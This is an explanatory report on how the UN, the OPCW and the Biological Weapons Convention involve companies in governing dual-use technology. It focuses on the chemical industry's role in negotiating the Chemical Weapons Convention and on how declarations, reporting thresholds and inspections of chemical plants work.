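# How the United Nations Works with Companies on Dual-Use Technology, from Chemical Weapons to AI

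## Why UN technology talks need companies, and how companies take part

Dual-use technology is materials, equipment, knowledge or software that has legitimate civilian uses but can also be used to make weapons or cause serious harm. Governments have tried to control it through treaties, UN resolutions and, since 2026, two UN bodies on artificial intelligence: a Scientific Panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue. But most of the technology belongs to companies. Chemical firms run the plants, biotechnology firms keep the microbial strains, and software firms write the code and train the models. Diplomats who want workable rules have to deal with these firms, even though companies cannot sign treaties or vote on them.

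Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in inks, but the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, lists it in *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2018) as a precursor, or ingredient, of sulfur mustard (mustard gas). The tanks in which a vaccine maker grows microbes could also grow a pathogen for a weapon. A security firm can run a hacking program to find the holes in a client's network, and a thief can run the same program to get in. A customs officer or inspector learns little about an object's purpose by looking only at the object. Officials also need to know who has it, how much there is and how it is used, and the company usually knows that best.

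Official definitions of "dual-use" vary, and *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), edited by Elisa Harris for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, collects several. The European Commission and US export regulations define dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. A 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences focuses instead on users, who could apply the same technology to improve human life or to commit bioterrorism. Researchers at the University of Maryland also included well-meant research that accidentally causes harm. The definition affects which companies a rule covers. A list of items mostly affects manufacturers and exporters, while a definition based on misuse can also cover a laboratory or AI developer whose product is not on any list.

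Governments also depend on companies more in some fields than in others. Harris explains in *Concluding Observations*, the book's last chapter, that nuclear technology began as government weapons work. Fewer than ten countries supplied reactors and the technology for enriching or reprocessing nuclear fuel, and governments mostly dealt with commercial interests in their own internal deliberations. Biological and information technology began as civilian work, and their most important stakeholders are private companies, universities and individuals. When Harris wrote, the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, had export controls on more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of biological equipment. Cyber weapons, by contrast, need no special materials. The UN Secretary-General's *Current developments in science and technology* (2025) warns that AI tools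 for designing proteins may help someone develop agents that evade export controls.

### How a treaty reaches a company

Much of the experience of involving companies comes from two weapons treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare civilian chemical plants and open them to inspection. A declaration is a report on a facility and its activities that a state compiles, often with information from companies, and sends to the treaty body. For the CWC, that body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors.

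The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older and has much less institutional support. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. According to a 2025 background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling…*, the treaty had 189 states parties (countries legally bound by it) and no organisation to carry it out. The support unit is approved for a staff of four. States parties are supposed to exchange information every year on matters including vaccine plants, but no inspector checks what they send. By 12 September 2025, 108 had sent theirs.

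Both treaties bind states, so their duties reach companies through national law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory, including companies, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. Each state must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other states.

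A plant that makes thiodiglycol reports to its country's National Authority, which reports to the OPCW in The Hague. The chemical is in Schedule 2, the middle of three lists that rank chemicals partly by how much ordinary commercial use they have. An OPCW checklist for legislators calls for national laws that require companies to report what the National Authority needs for its declarations, with regulations setting the quantities at which this duty applies. India's bill, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, would require firms in relevant activities to register, and would have the National Authority check declarations, coordinate inspections and protect confidential information. According to the OPCW, how much a state has to legislate depends on its constitution, its existing laws and the size of its chemical industry.

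If something goes wrong, the OPCW's Executive Council takes the matter up with the state, which has to deal with the company.

States also make the decisions, often by consensus, meaning that no state present objects. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the yearly conference of states parties tries to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it can't, the chair delays any vote for 24 hours to keep trying, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. BWC rules also allow votes, but one would be unprecedented, according to CBW Events, a reporting service that follows the meetings.

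The December 2025 BWC meeting shows how deciding by consensus can stall talks. States had set aside three days, but CBW Events reports in *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) that the chair opened and closed the meeting on the first day after procedural objections from one delegation, Russia. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records no consensus on the programme of work or even on the rules of procedure. A consensus rule helps a company that opposes a proposal, since persuading one government may be enough to stop it, but the same rule makes it harder for a company that wants a common international standard to get one.

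### Where the talks take place

The talks that people often call "the UN" take place in bodies with quite different powers over companies and different rules for letting them take part.

The General Assembly and the Security Council are organs of the UN itself. The Council can bind every member state, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires governments to pass laws that keep weapons materials away from terrorists. The Assembly sets up working groups and other processes. For each one, states decide the stakeholder modalities, the rules that determine which outside organisations may attend, speak or submit papers, and who may exclude them.

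The states parties to the BWC decide what its meetings may do. The UN provides services for the meetings, and its disarmament office in Geneva houses the support unit, which the states parties pay for. UN staff cannot overrule a state party that blocks the agenda.

The OPCW is more independent of the UN. Its relationship agreement with the UN, which the General Assembly approved in *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), recognises it as an "independent, autonomous international organization". It reports to the UN and must bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but it has its own budget, staff and confidentiality rules. A chemical company that hands over sensitive data is therefore giving it to a permanent institution with a legal duty to protect it, which the BWC has never had.

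Industry affects who governs the OPCW. Article VIII gives the Executive Council 41 seats and, as a rule, reserves 16 of them for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so those 16 states could block one if they voted together. Companies hold none of the seats, but a firm in a country with a large chemical industry is more likely to have its government on the Council.

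### What companies do, and how they get in

A company can deal with a UN process or treaty body in six roles, and a large firm may hold several at once.

- A technical adviser explains what a plant or a model can do and what a proposed rule would involve. The Secretary-General's report notes that developers of large language models have begun preliminary assessments of the risks their products could pose to international security. National AI safety institutes in some countries have made similar assessments, which gives governments a partial check on what the companies tell them.
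- A lobbyist tries to change the outcome. Harris cites the US biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries, which opposed on-site inspections during the failed attempt to add a compliance protocol to the BWC.
- An inspected party opens its site and records to outsiders, usually with some right to shield unrelated secrets (under the CWC, "managed access").
- An implementer carries out controls itself. Two trade associations in synthetic biology, for instance, committed their industry to screening customers' orders.
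- A funder pays for meetings, research or assistance, and may expect a say in return.
- An employer releases a member of staff to serve on an expert body in a personal capacity.

States are still arguing over the last two. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes negotiations in August 2026 on a fund for international cooperation. The United States objected to text that would allow money from sources other than states parties, while the Netherlands insisted that the European Union, which is not a state party, be able to contribute. Delegations also disagreed about donors' role in the small group steering the work. The dispute was about the EU, but "sources other than states parties", read literally, would also include companies.

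At the same session, states discussed a planned panel of scientific advisers. They had long agreed that its members should act as individuals, but could not agree on how to deal with a member who hid a conflict of interest, or whether the state that nominated the person would share the blame. Some feared that declarations of interest would be ineffective without penalties. CBW Events answers that experts take them seriously because those who make false ones can lose future posts and funding. That argument is more reassuring for academics with a public reputation to protect than for someone whose career depends on one employer with a stake in the advice.

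Companies usually enter by one of five routes:

| Route | Who opens the door | For whom the person speaks |
|---|---|---|
| National delegation | A government, which names its own advisers | The state |
| Trade association | The association's members, once the forum admits the association | The industry |
| Accredited observer | The states in the meeting, under its rules | The organisation on the badge |
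| Invited guest | The chair, the secretariat or a host government | The company, usually for one session |
| Expert panel | An appointing official or body, often from names that states put forward | Formally, only the expert |

The first route, a place on a state's delegation, gets a company closest to the drafting and can be the hardest for outsiders to see. Article VIII lets each state bring advisers to the OPCW's conference and sets no condition on who employs them. An industry chemist who attends as an adviser shares the privileges and immunities that delegates need for their work. Observers are easier to identify but less involved in drafting. Thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended the one-day BWC meeting of December 2025, alongside 119 national delegations. The meeting's report has no separate category for companies, and a firm without a place on a delegation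 would normally need to attend through an association or by invitation. In chemistry, the association is the International Council of Chemical Associations, which the Union of International Associations lists among the OPCW's outside links in *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board set an early pattern for expert panels. The Director-General appoints its members for their expertise, in consultation with states parties, which may submit lists of candidates. Members serve as individuals, as do members of the UN's AI panel.

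### The exchange, and what can go wrong with it

Governments need companies' knowledge and access to their sites. Negotiators cannot sensibly set a reporting threshold for a chemical without some idea of how much of it ordinary plants use, and inspectors cannot check a site they cannot enter. Companies want secrecy for their processes, low costs, and rules that stay stable long enough to plan around. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses some of these concerns by requiring the OPCW to verify in the "least intrusive manner possible" that still meets its objectives, ask only for information it needs, and take every precaution to protect what it learns.

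Companies can use the same access that makes them useful to weaken rules in their own favor. A manufacturer might tell its government that a proposed inspection would expose a valuable process. This may be true, or it may be an excuse to avoid inspection, and officials without their own experts will struggle to tell which. Excluding companies would leave officials knowing even less. It is better to test the claim, for instance with a trial inspection at a volunteer's site, which lets both sides see what the procedure exposes. Governments can also ask rival firms, academics or their own laboratories whether the claim is true. All of this takes money and staff, and a four-person support unit cannot do much of it.

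Accountability also differs between legal duties and voluntary commitments. A chemical plant that hides a report required by national law can be prosecuted. A company that volunteers safety assessments, or screens orders because its trade association promised to, may face no legal penalty if it stops. Its customers might object, though they may never find out.

The chemical, biological, trade, cyber and AI cases differ a great deal in their rules and results, but the same four questions make them comparable:

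1. Who got in? The answer covers the companies that took part, the route they used, and anyone with a stake who stayed outside.
2. What did they supply? It might be technical knowledge, entry to a site, money, staff time or political support.
3. What protected their secrets? A treaty duty of confidentiality gives a firm more to rely on than an official's promise.
4. Who could hold them to account? That could be a court, a regulator, a treaty body acting through a state, or nobody.

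## How the chemical industry helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of about 40 states. It began systematic work on a ban in 1980 and from 1984 kept a shared draft, the "rolling text". Chemical companies had no seat in the negotiations, but they influenced the result through scientific meetings, practice inspections of working plants, a 1989 conference in Canberra and, in the 1990s, the US debate over ratification.

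The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left countries free to make and store it. A ban on production was harder to write, because many ingredients of chemical weapons, such as thiodiglycol, are ordinary commercial goods. Pesticide makers handle some of the phosphorus compounds that a nerve agent programme would need. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explains that satellites are little use for telling commercial production from weapons production. Inspectors would therefore need access to private plants, of which the world had tens of thousands. The office called this unprecedented. Earlier arms control treaties had mostly limited deployed weapons and had rarely covered factories.

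The Soviet Union objected to the inspections that the United States proposed in 1984, calling them too intrusive and a threat to peaceful economic activity. Western governments were demanding inspections that their own companies would also have to host. Bernauer (1990) reports in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, that the worry about commercial secrets came mainly from Western countries, because their chemical plants belonged to private competitors.

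### Phosphorus accounts and plant visits

Between 1970 and 1972, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted a working party of experts from East and West to study whether "phosphorus accountancy" could replace some of the inspectors' work (Trapp, 2012, *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The main nerve agents all contain phosphorus. If a country records how much phosphorus enters its industry and how much leaves in known products, a secret weapons programme should show up as a gap between the two figures.

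Tracking a country's phosphorus is a poor way to detect production of the nerve agent sarin, because industry uses so much more phosphorus than a weapons programme would. Sarin is about 22 percent phosphorus by weight, so a thousand tonnes of it contains about 220 tonnes. A country whose fertiliser and chemical plants use a million tonnes of phosphorus a year could miss 10,000 tonnes even if it measured the flow to within 1 percent. Leaving out fertiliser would reduce the error, but someone would then have to know which plants use the rest and what they make from it. Tracking phosphorus would also miss mustard gas, which contains none.

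From 1974 the Pugwash movement, a network of scientists concerned with weapons and disarmament, ran workshops on the policy, law and chemistry of a chemical weapons ban. Participants visited chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands, East Germany and other countries during the 1980s. Negotiators used the workshops to explore issues that were not yet ready for formal talks. An official could learn from a plant manager what a reactor's records look like, for example, without committing a government to inspecting them. Matoušek writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Role of Engineers and Scientists* that a Pugwash study group also brought independent experts and Geneva negotiators together at least once a year.

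These contacts continued when official relations were bad. An article in the Pugwash Newsletter (1982) expressed despair about reaching a treaty after the United States decided to produce a new generation of chemical weapons, but described Pugwash as the only place where experts from opposing sides could talk privately and freely. Access to these talks was still limited, since Canada had just refused visas to two Soviet participants in a Pugwash conference.

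In 1991, SIPRI and Pugwash returned to industrial chemistry with a joint study of how to verify the uses of thiodiglycol. According to Trapp, who later worked for the OPCW, the study cleared up many technical questions about inspecting industry. By then the companies' associations had already supported a treaty for several years, so the study came too late to have been what persuaded the companies.

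The chemical industry began lobbying as an organised group late in the negotiations. On 12 October 1987 the board of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 percent of American chemical manufacturing, endorsed the planned treaty with conditions. The association wanted the US government to press for protection of confidential business information, opposed any widening of the proposed checks on civilian production, and said that no routine system of checks could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions, and most offered advice on data reporting, inspection rules and the future OPCW's staff. Company representatives met negotiators in Geneva several times from 1987. In June 1989 the American, Canadian, Australian, European and Japanese associations met there for five days, both with each other and with delegations.

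### Rehearsing an inspection

Some governments had already started testing inspections with their own companies. The catalogue of the Harvard Sussex Program, a university research group on chemical and biological weapons, lists an eight-page Australian paper, dated 4 June 1986, on a trial inspection in the chemical industry. At least one Australian company was therefore willing to be inspected more than a year before the American manufacturers endorsed the treaty. Australia sent the Conference a second, 23-page report in April 1989. Egypt also reported a trial, and France reported two.

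According to Conference on Disarmament records, West Germany held a trial inspection on 9 February 1989 at a multi-purpose plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The trial tested whether the September 1988 version of the draft convention, known as the rolling text, gave inspectors workable criteria for verifying that a plant was not producing weapons. It also tested whether inspectors who applied those criteria could be certain enough that a civilian plant served only permitted purposes.

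Multi-purpose plants are harder to inspect without exposing confidential business information than plants built for a single product. Their operators use the same vessels for different products in turn, so inspectors see only what is in the vessels that day. To learn what the plant made six months earlier, inspectors need batch records, stock ledgers and sales documents, which are also the papers a competitor would most like to read.

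National trials could show whether an inspection procedure was workable and how much information it exposed, but not whether companies could trust the people who would eventually carry it out. Companies most feared a foreign inspector with ties to a rival, and a German firm that showed its records to German officials did not face that risk.

Negotiators added a category of "other" plants to the treaty's three lists of chemicals. These plants make none of the listed chemicals, but some have equipment and staff that could switch to making them. *Other Chemical Production Facilities Inspections* (Mathews, 2008) includes the late-1980s trials at multi-purpose plants and organophosphorus pesticide plants in the history of this category. Australia also ran a trial at a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility" and submitted a report on it in February 1992, together with a survey of its chemical industry.

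By 1991, trial inspections also served as training. In August, Australia held a workshop in Melbourne for chemists from South East Asia and the South Pacific, most of whose governments had no seat in the Geneva talks. The participants carried out a trial inspection of a local chemical plant to see how routine visits would work, according to McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*.

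Meanwhile, confidentiality in chemical industry inspections had become a formal item of negotiation, and a working group under a Czechoslovak chairman considered it in early 1989 (Conference on Disarmament, 1989).

### The Canberra conference

The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. The United States and Australia had first planned a narrower meeting. When US Secretary of State James Baker announced it in March, its subject was trade in chemicals and equipment that could help a country make chemical weapons. Many non-aligned countries saw this as a push for export controls, which they already considered discriminatory, and some might have boycotted the meeting. By June Australia had changed the theme to support for the treaty. In August the Group of 21, a bloc of non-aligned and neutral states in the Geneva talks, still warned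 that the conference must not become a rival negotiation or lead to restrictions on their chemical industries.

Accounts differ on how many governments attended the conference. Australia's prime minister, Hawke (1989), counted 65 in a press release four days after it closed. Bernauer gives 66 states. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, filed from Canberra, reported 70 governments. McCormack's count is the best documented, because it draws on the conference's own directory of delegations, and it gives 66 states and four international organisations. The newspaper probably included the four organisations in its total.

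Libya and Syria did not attend. Iran and Iraq did, a year after the end of their war, in which Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents on a large scale. The newspaper listed both countries among the parties to the industry's agreement. European industries with links to Libya's weapons programme were also parties.

On the third day the industry representatives issued a seven-point statement expressing "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and calling for a global treaty that would destroy all stockpiles and weapons plants. They promised to work with governments towards the treaty and to keep talking to them until it took effect. They also announced a permanent industry forum in Geneva, open to companies outside the industrialised countries, to replace the informal arrangements of the previous two years. The statement gave negotiators a public commitment that they could hold the associations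 to, although it created no legal duties and named no penalty for a company that ignored it.

American, European, Japanese and Australian industry groups had negotiated privately for months to reach agreement. The large producers had disagreed about letting inspectors into private plants, and protecting industrial secrets was still a main issue in Geneva. The last obstacle was that delegates from poorer countries feared a ban would become an excuse to deny them chemicals and technology. The statement addressed this fear by supporting a treaty that would protect the "free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals and transfer of technology". The exporting companies gave up little by supporting this, since they wanted to sell.

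The newspaper also reported that the pledge came from representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers, without giving a basis for the figure. It is more believable as a share of output than of firms. The American association had only 175 member companies, which made about 90 percent of the country's basic chemicals. Many small manufacturers belonged to no association, and the Office of Technology Assessment later warned that the US government would struggle even to identify all the smaller firms with duties under the treaty. The representatives in Canberra could speak for most chemical production, but much less clearly for the small plants that would also have to file reports.

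Some associations offered more immediate action. The American manufacturers announced a voluntary programme under which their members would review export procedures, train staff, keep records of sensitive exports and report suspicious orders to the government. Associations in West Germany, Britain, Italy, France, Switzerland and Japan said they had similar arrangements or soon would. These promises were close to the conference's original subject, which governments had dropped because a binding version was too divisive.

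### Why the companies supported a treaty

The chemical industry supported the treaty even though it would bring paperwork, inspectors and some risk to trade secrets. The most familiar explanation is damage to the industry's reputation. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. News reports soon afterwards suggested that Iraq's nerve agent programme relied on chemicals from Western countries and on facilities that West German firms had built. Around the turn of 1989, Rabta, a Libyan weapons plant that German firms had helped to supply, caused a diplomatic row and embarrassed the West German government.

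The American manufacturers endorsed the treaty in October 1987, before the Rabta scandal broke, so Libya cannot have been their reason, although Iraq may have been. Rabta fits the timing of the Canberra statement much better. In *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, Hawke (1989) argued that without a treaty honest traders would face suspicion and discrimination. He was speaking as a host trying to win companies over, so the speech is better evidence of what the Australian government thought would persuade them than of what did.

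Companies also had reason to fear national rules, which were multiplying. Australia began to require export licences for eight chemicals in August 1984, and by early 1987 it had decided to add 22 more. In June 1985 it brought together 15 exporting countries to coordinate their controls. This was the start of the Australia Group, but its members still differed over what to control and how. By 1989 the United States restricted more than 40 chemicals. For a company selling across several borders, one international standard might be easier to follow than many national lists. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the prospect of looser US export controls towards treaty members gave American companies "a strong incentive" to support the treaty, though it expected the change in controls to take years.

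The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them three years after it took effect. In 1987, nobody knew which countries would join, so the ban mattered little. Ten years later, the United States still had not ratified the treaty, so the ban mattered a great deal to American exporters.

A few people inside the industry seem to have cared about the ban for its own sake. Will Carpenter, a vice-president of the agricultural chemicals company Monsanto, represented American manufacturers to the US government during the negotiations. In March 1992, Carpenter (1992) wrote on Monsanto letterhead to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a campaigner against chemical weapons, about a paper on disabling chemicals. He favoured clearer treaty language on riot control agents if this did not cause too much delay, although the issue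 had little to do with Monsanto's trade secrets. Carpenter later became the first vice-chairman of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and described its early work in *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*. Someone like Carpenter could explain manufacturers and campaigners to each other, but could not have committed 175 companies without a business case.

Bernauer's simpler account fits the dates best. The industry took little interest until 1986 or 1987, when the talks sped up and a treaty came within reach. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted short-notice inspections with no right of refusal, which removed an obstacle that had held up the talks for years. The American association gave its endorsement two months later. Once a treaty looked likely, companies could gain more by helping to write the inspection rules than by opposing the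 treaty. Reputation and export controls then gave them more reasons to stay involved.

Companies made the inspection system more workable, but they did not end the Cold War deadlock over whether to have one, or settle the last disputes in Geneva. *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001) concludes that political change in the Soviet Union did more to shape the outcome than the general wish for compromise. About a fifth of the draft treaty, known as the rolling text, was still in brackets or footnotes when Australia tabled a complete compromise draft in March 1992. The negotiators finished that September.

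### What the companies won and lost

The companies were most successful in negotiating protections for confidential information. The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality and provides for advance notice of inspections, limits on their length and agreements on what inspectors may do at a particular plant. Companies can also cover sensitive equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a well-prepared company could manage the risk of industrial espionage, and that inspections might add only slightly to it because spies had so many other methods. Industry contributed to that study. Carpenter sat on its advisory panel, and DuPont, Dow and the manufacturers' association supplied reviewers, as did government bodies and universities.

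The American manufacturers were less successful in limiting the treaty's scope. In 1987 they had asked that the checks on civilian production not be widened, but the final treaty also covers "other" plants that make no listed chemical. It also allows a state to demand a challenge inspection, a visit based on suspicion, at any site, although the office thought these unlikely at chemical plants that already received routine visits.

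Reporting was another burden. Each country had to send its first declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and annual production reports within 90 days of the end of each year. These deadlines were shorter than those for most domestic reporting, and some companies would need new accounting routines to meet them. The office expected paperwork to increase only marginally for large firms but proportionately more for small ones, which had played a much smaller part in the negotiations.

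Of the gains companies hoped for from the treaty, relief from export controls was the least certain. The Australia Group had presented its controls as a way to slow the spread of chemical weapons until a treaty took effect. The group continued after the Convention took effect, and Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* marks its fourth decade. The companies' governments also kept their national control lists alongside the treaty.

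### Ratification in the US Senate

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, and in September 1996 supporters withdrew the treaty from the floor because they expected to lose. That autumn, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which started a 180-day countdown to the treaty's entry into force on 29 April 1997. If the United States had not ratified by then, it would miss the first conference of states parties, and American companies would eventually face the trade penalty.

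Industry support made it harder for opponents to argue that the treaty would burden American businesses and expose their secrets to foreign inspectors, since those businesses' main association wanted the treaty. Bernauer had predicted in 1990 that talking to industry early would remove possible sources of opposition in national parliaments, and Trapp considers the support of industry and civil society critical to ratification in many countries. Industry backing did much less to reassure senators who doubted that other countries would comply or that anyone could catch them if they cheated.

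The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Eight changed votes would have defeated it, so the support of the manufacturers' association may well have been necessary, but the vote count doesn't show how many senators it persuaded. That support had not been enough to win approval in 1996, although the association had backed the treaty for nine years by then.

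US approval also came with protections that went beyond the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) describes provisions that let the president block a challenge inspection and that forbid inspectors to send chemical samples abroad for analysis. These provisions were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets. Supporters of the treaty objected that letting a country refuse challenge inspections defeats their purpose, and that other governments could use the American exceptions to justify their own.

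## Chemical plants under international inspection

By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 facilities to the OPCW under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most are commercial plants that make none of the chemicals listed in the convention. Their owners report to their governments every year, but OPCW inspectors visit only about 200 sites a year.

### Which plants have to report

The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sulfur mustard, that countries have made or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. States may make them only in small amounts and for a few purposes, including medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The treaty also covers "other" plants, which make no listed chemical but might be able to switch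 to making one.

Whether a company must report, and whether inspectors may visit, depends mainly on how much of a chemical it handles in a year. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Verification Annex, Part VII* gives the limits for Schedule 2 chemicals, and *Verification Annex, Part IX* gives those for "other" plants. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the UK National Authority (2025) gives the reporting limit, and *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the inspection limit.

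| What the plant handles | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, chemical marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, any other chemical | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B, including thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, added together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
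| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 limits apply to companies that process or consume a chemical as well as to those that make it, so an ink manufacturer that uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to report. American regulations also count the thiodiglycol in concentrated mixtures. A plant that makes 800 kilograms of it pure and another 300 kilograms in a concentrated mixture has therefore passed the one-tonne limit. Only production counts for "other" plants, and sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

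### From the first report to the inspectors' findings

Suppose a company makes thiodiglycol for ink manufacturers. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) places the chemical in part B of Schedule 2, so the annual thresholds are 1 tonne for a declaration and 10 tonnes for an inspection. The plant makes 600 kilograms in 2025, which is too little to report. A large order will raise output to 14 tonnes in 2026, after which the company expects to make 800 kilograms a year.

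The plan alone creates a duty to report. States must declare expected activity at least 60 days before the year begins, so the company has to tell its National Authority in the autumn of 2025. If the order had come in March 2026 instead, the state would have had to declare the additional production at least five days before it started. By the end of March 2027, the state must also declare what the plant made in 2026.

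The company's report gives the plant's address, owner, main activities and production capacity, and whether the plant makes only thiodiglycol or other products too. It also covers how much of the chemical is produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and what it is for. In Britain the National Authority contacts about 350 organisations a year for this information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. British law requires them to supply it and to let OPCW inspectors in.

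The National Authority sends these details to the OPCW in The Hague, along with national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical and a breakdown of trade by country. The OPCW can then compare one country's exports with another's imports. Other governments may ask for the list of declared sites, which gives their addresses, activities and chemicals but not each plant's tonnages or capacity.

Producing 14 tonnes makes the plant subject to routine inspections, which are planned visits that imply no accusation. Inspectors must first visit within a year of the declaration. The OPCW then decides when to return based on the risk the site poses, and keeps the timing unpredictable. These rules allow at most two routine visits a year. Because the limits also apply to output in the previous three calendar years, the plant stays open to inspection until the end of 2029, even though it makes only 800 kilograms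 a year from 2027.

The company gets little warning. The OPCW must notify the state at least 48 hours before inspectors reach the plant, and *Verification Annex, Part II*, which covers inspections in general, gives the state one hour to acknowledge the notice. The notice names the inspectors, but by then the state can no longer object to them. It can strike people from the OPCW's list only before the notice arrives. During the negotiations, companies feared that an inspector might have ties to a rival. The state's right to strike names gives them some protection, provided their government knows about the ties.

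Plant managers brief the team for up to three hours. The inspectors then have up to 96 hours to check that the site is making no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that its output matches the declaration and that no thiodiglycol has gone to a banned use. They can follow the process from the raw materials store, along the feed lines and past the outside of the reaction vessels to waste treatment. They may not operate any equipment themselves.

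Much of the work is bookkeeping. If the plant began 2026 with 1 tonne in stock, made 14 tonnes, sold 11 and used 2 on site, it should have 2 tonnes at the end of the year. If the stock records show only 1 tonne, the managers have to account for the missing tonne, perhaps with paperwork for a spoiled batch. Inspectors can also interview employees in the presence of a government representative. Plant or government staff normally take the samples and photographs that inspectors ask for, and the inspectors analyse samples on site where possible.

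Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the managers and government representatives. A representative of the state countersigns the document. In India, the company also gets a copy, according to the country's National Authority. The inspectors write a confidential final report within 10 days, and the state can add comments before it goes to the OPCW's Director-General. If the report leaves doubts, the Director-General asks the state to clear them up. If the state can't, the Director-General informs the Executive Council.

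Inspections of "other" plants are lighter. The state gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors see records only if they and the state agree that this would help.

### What inspectors may see, and who decides

A company may be willing to prove that it makes no weapons but unwilling to show how it makes its products. Managed access lets it protect unrelated secrets if inspectors can answer their questions another way. *Verification Annex, Part X* sets out managed access for challenge inspections, but "other" plants can use it too. At a Schedule 2 site, a facility agreement between the state and the OPCW usually settles in advance where inspectors may go and what they may do. Without one, managed access applies when inspectors ask to go beyond the declared plant.

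Before inspectors come in, staff can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Staff can also ask for a sample test that shows only whether listed chemicals are present, so that the rest of the recipe stays secret. At a large site, inspectors may have to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, only one inspector may enter a sensitive area.

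The inspectors and the state negotiate these limits. The company can tell its government what it wants to hide, but the treaty gives the state, not the company, the right to hide it. In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the inspectors' concern. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If the thiodiglycol company covered a screen that showed its process temperatures, it could offer batch records with the temperatures blacked out. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can report any unanswered questions. Diplomats later wrote managed access into a draft inspection system for biological weapons.

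The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* governs how the information is handled afterwards. Inspectors may not make notes on unrelated things they happen to see. Within the OPCW, only staff who need confidential information for their work may see it. They sign secrecy agreements that expire five years after they leave, but the treaty's ban on disclosure has no end date. Some photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant.

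These rules protect companies through their governments. Information counts as confidential if the state marks it so, or if the Director-General thinks its release could harm the state or the working of the treaty. Harm to the company is not a separate test. The OPCW's *Section M* (2008) ties the level of protection to the classification, so a firm needs its National Authority to choose the right classification.

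A company also has limited remedies if its secrets leak. The Director-General must investigate if a state complains, and can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the special commission for confidentiality disputes hears cases between states and the OPCW. The OPCW is also not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable process this way cannot claim damages from it. The rules that limit what inspectors take away probably protect companies better than the procedures for dealing with leaks.

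### How many plants get a visit

In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) gave these figures for industry:

| Type of facility | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
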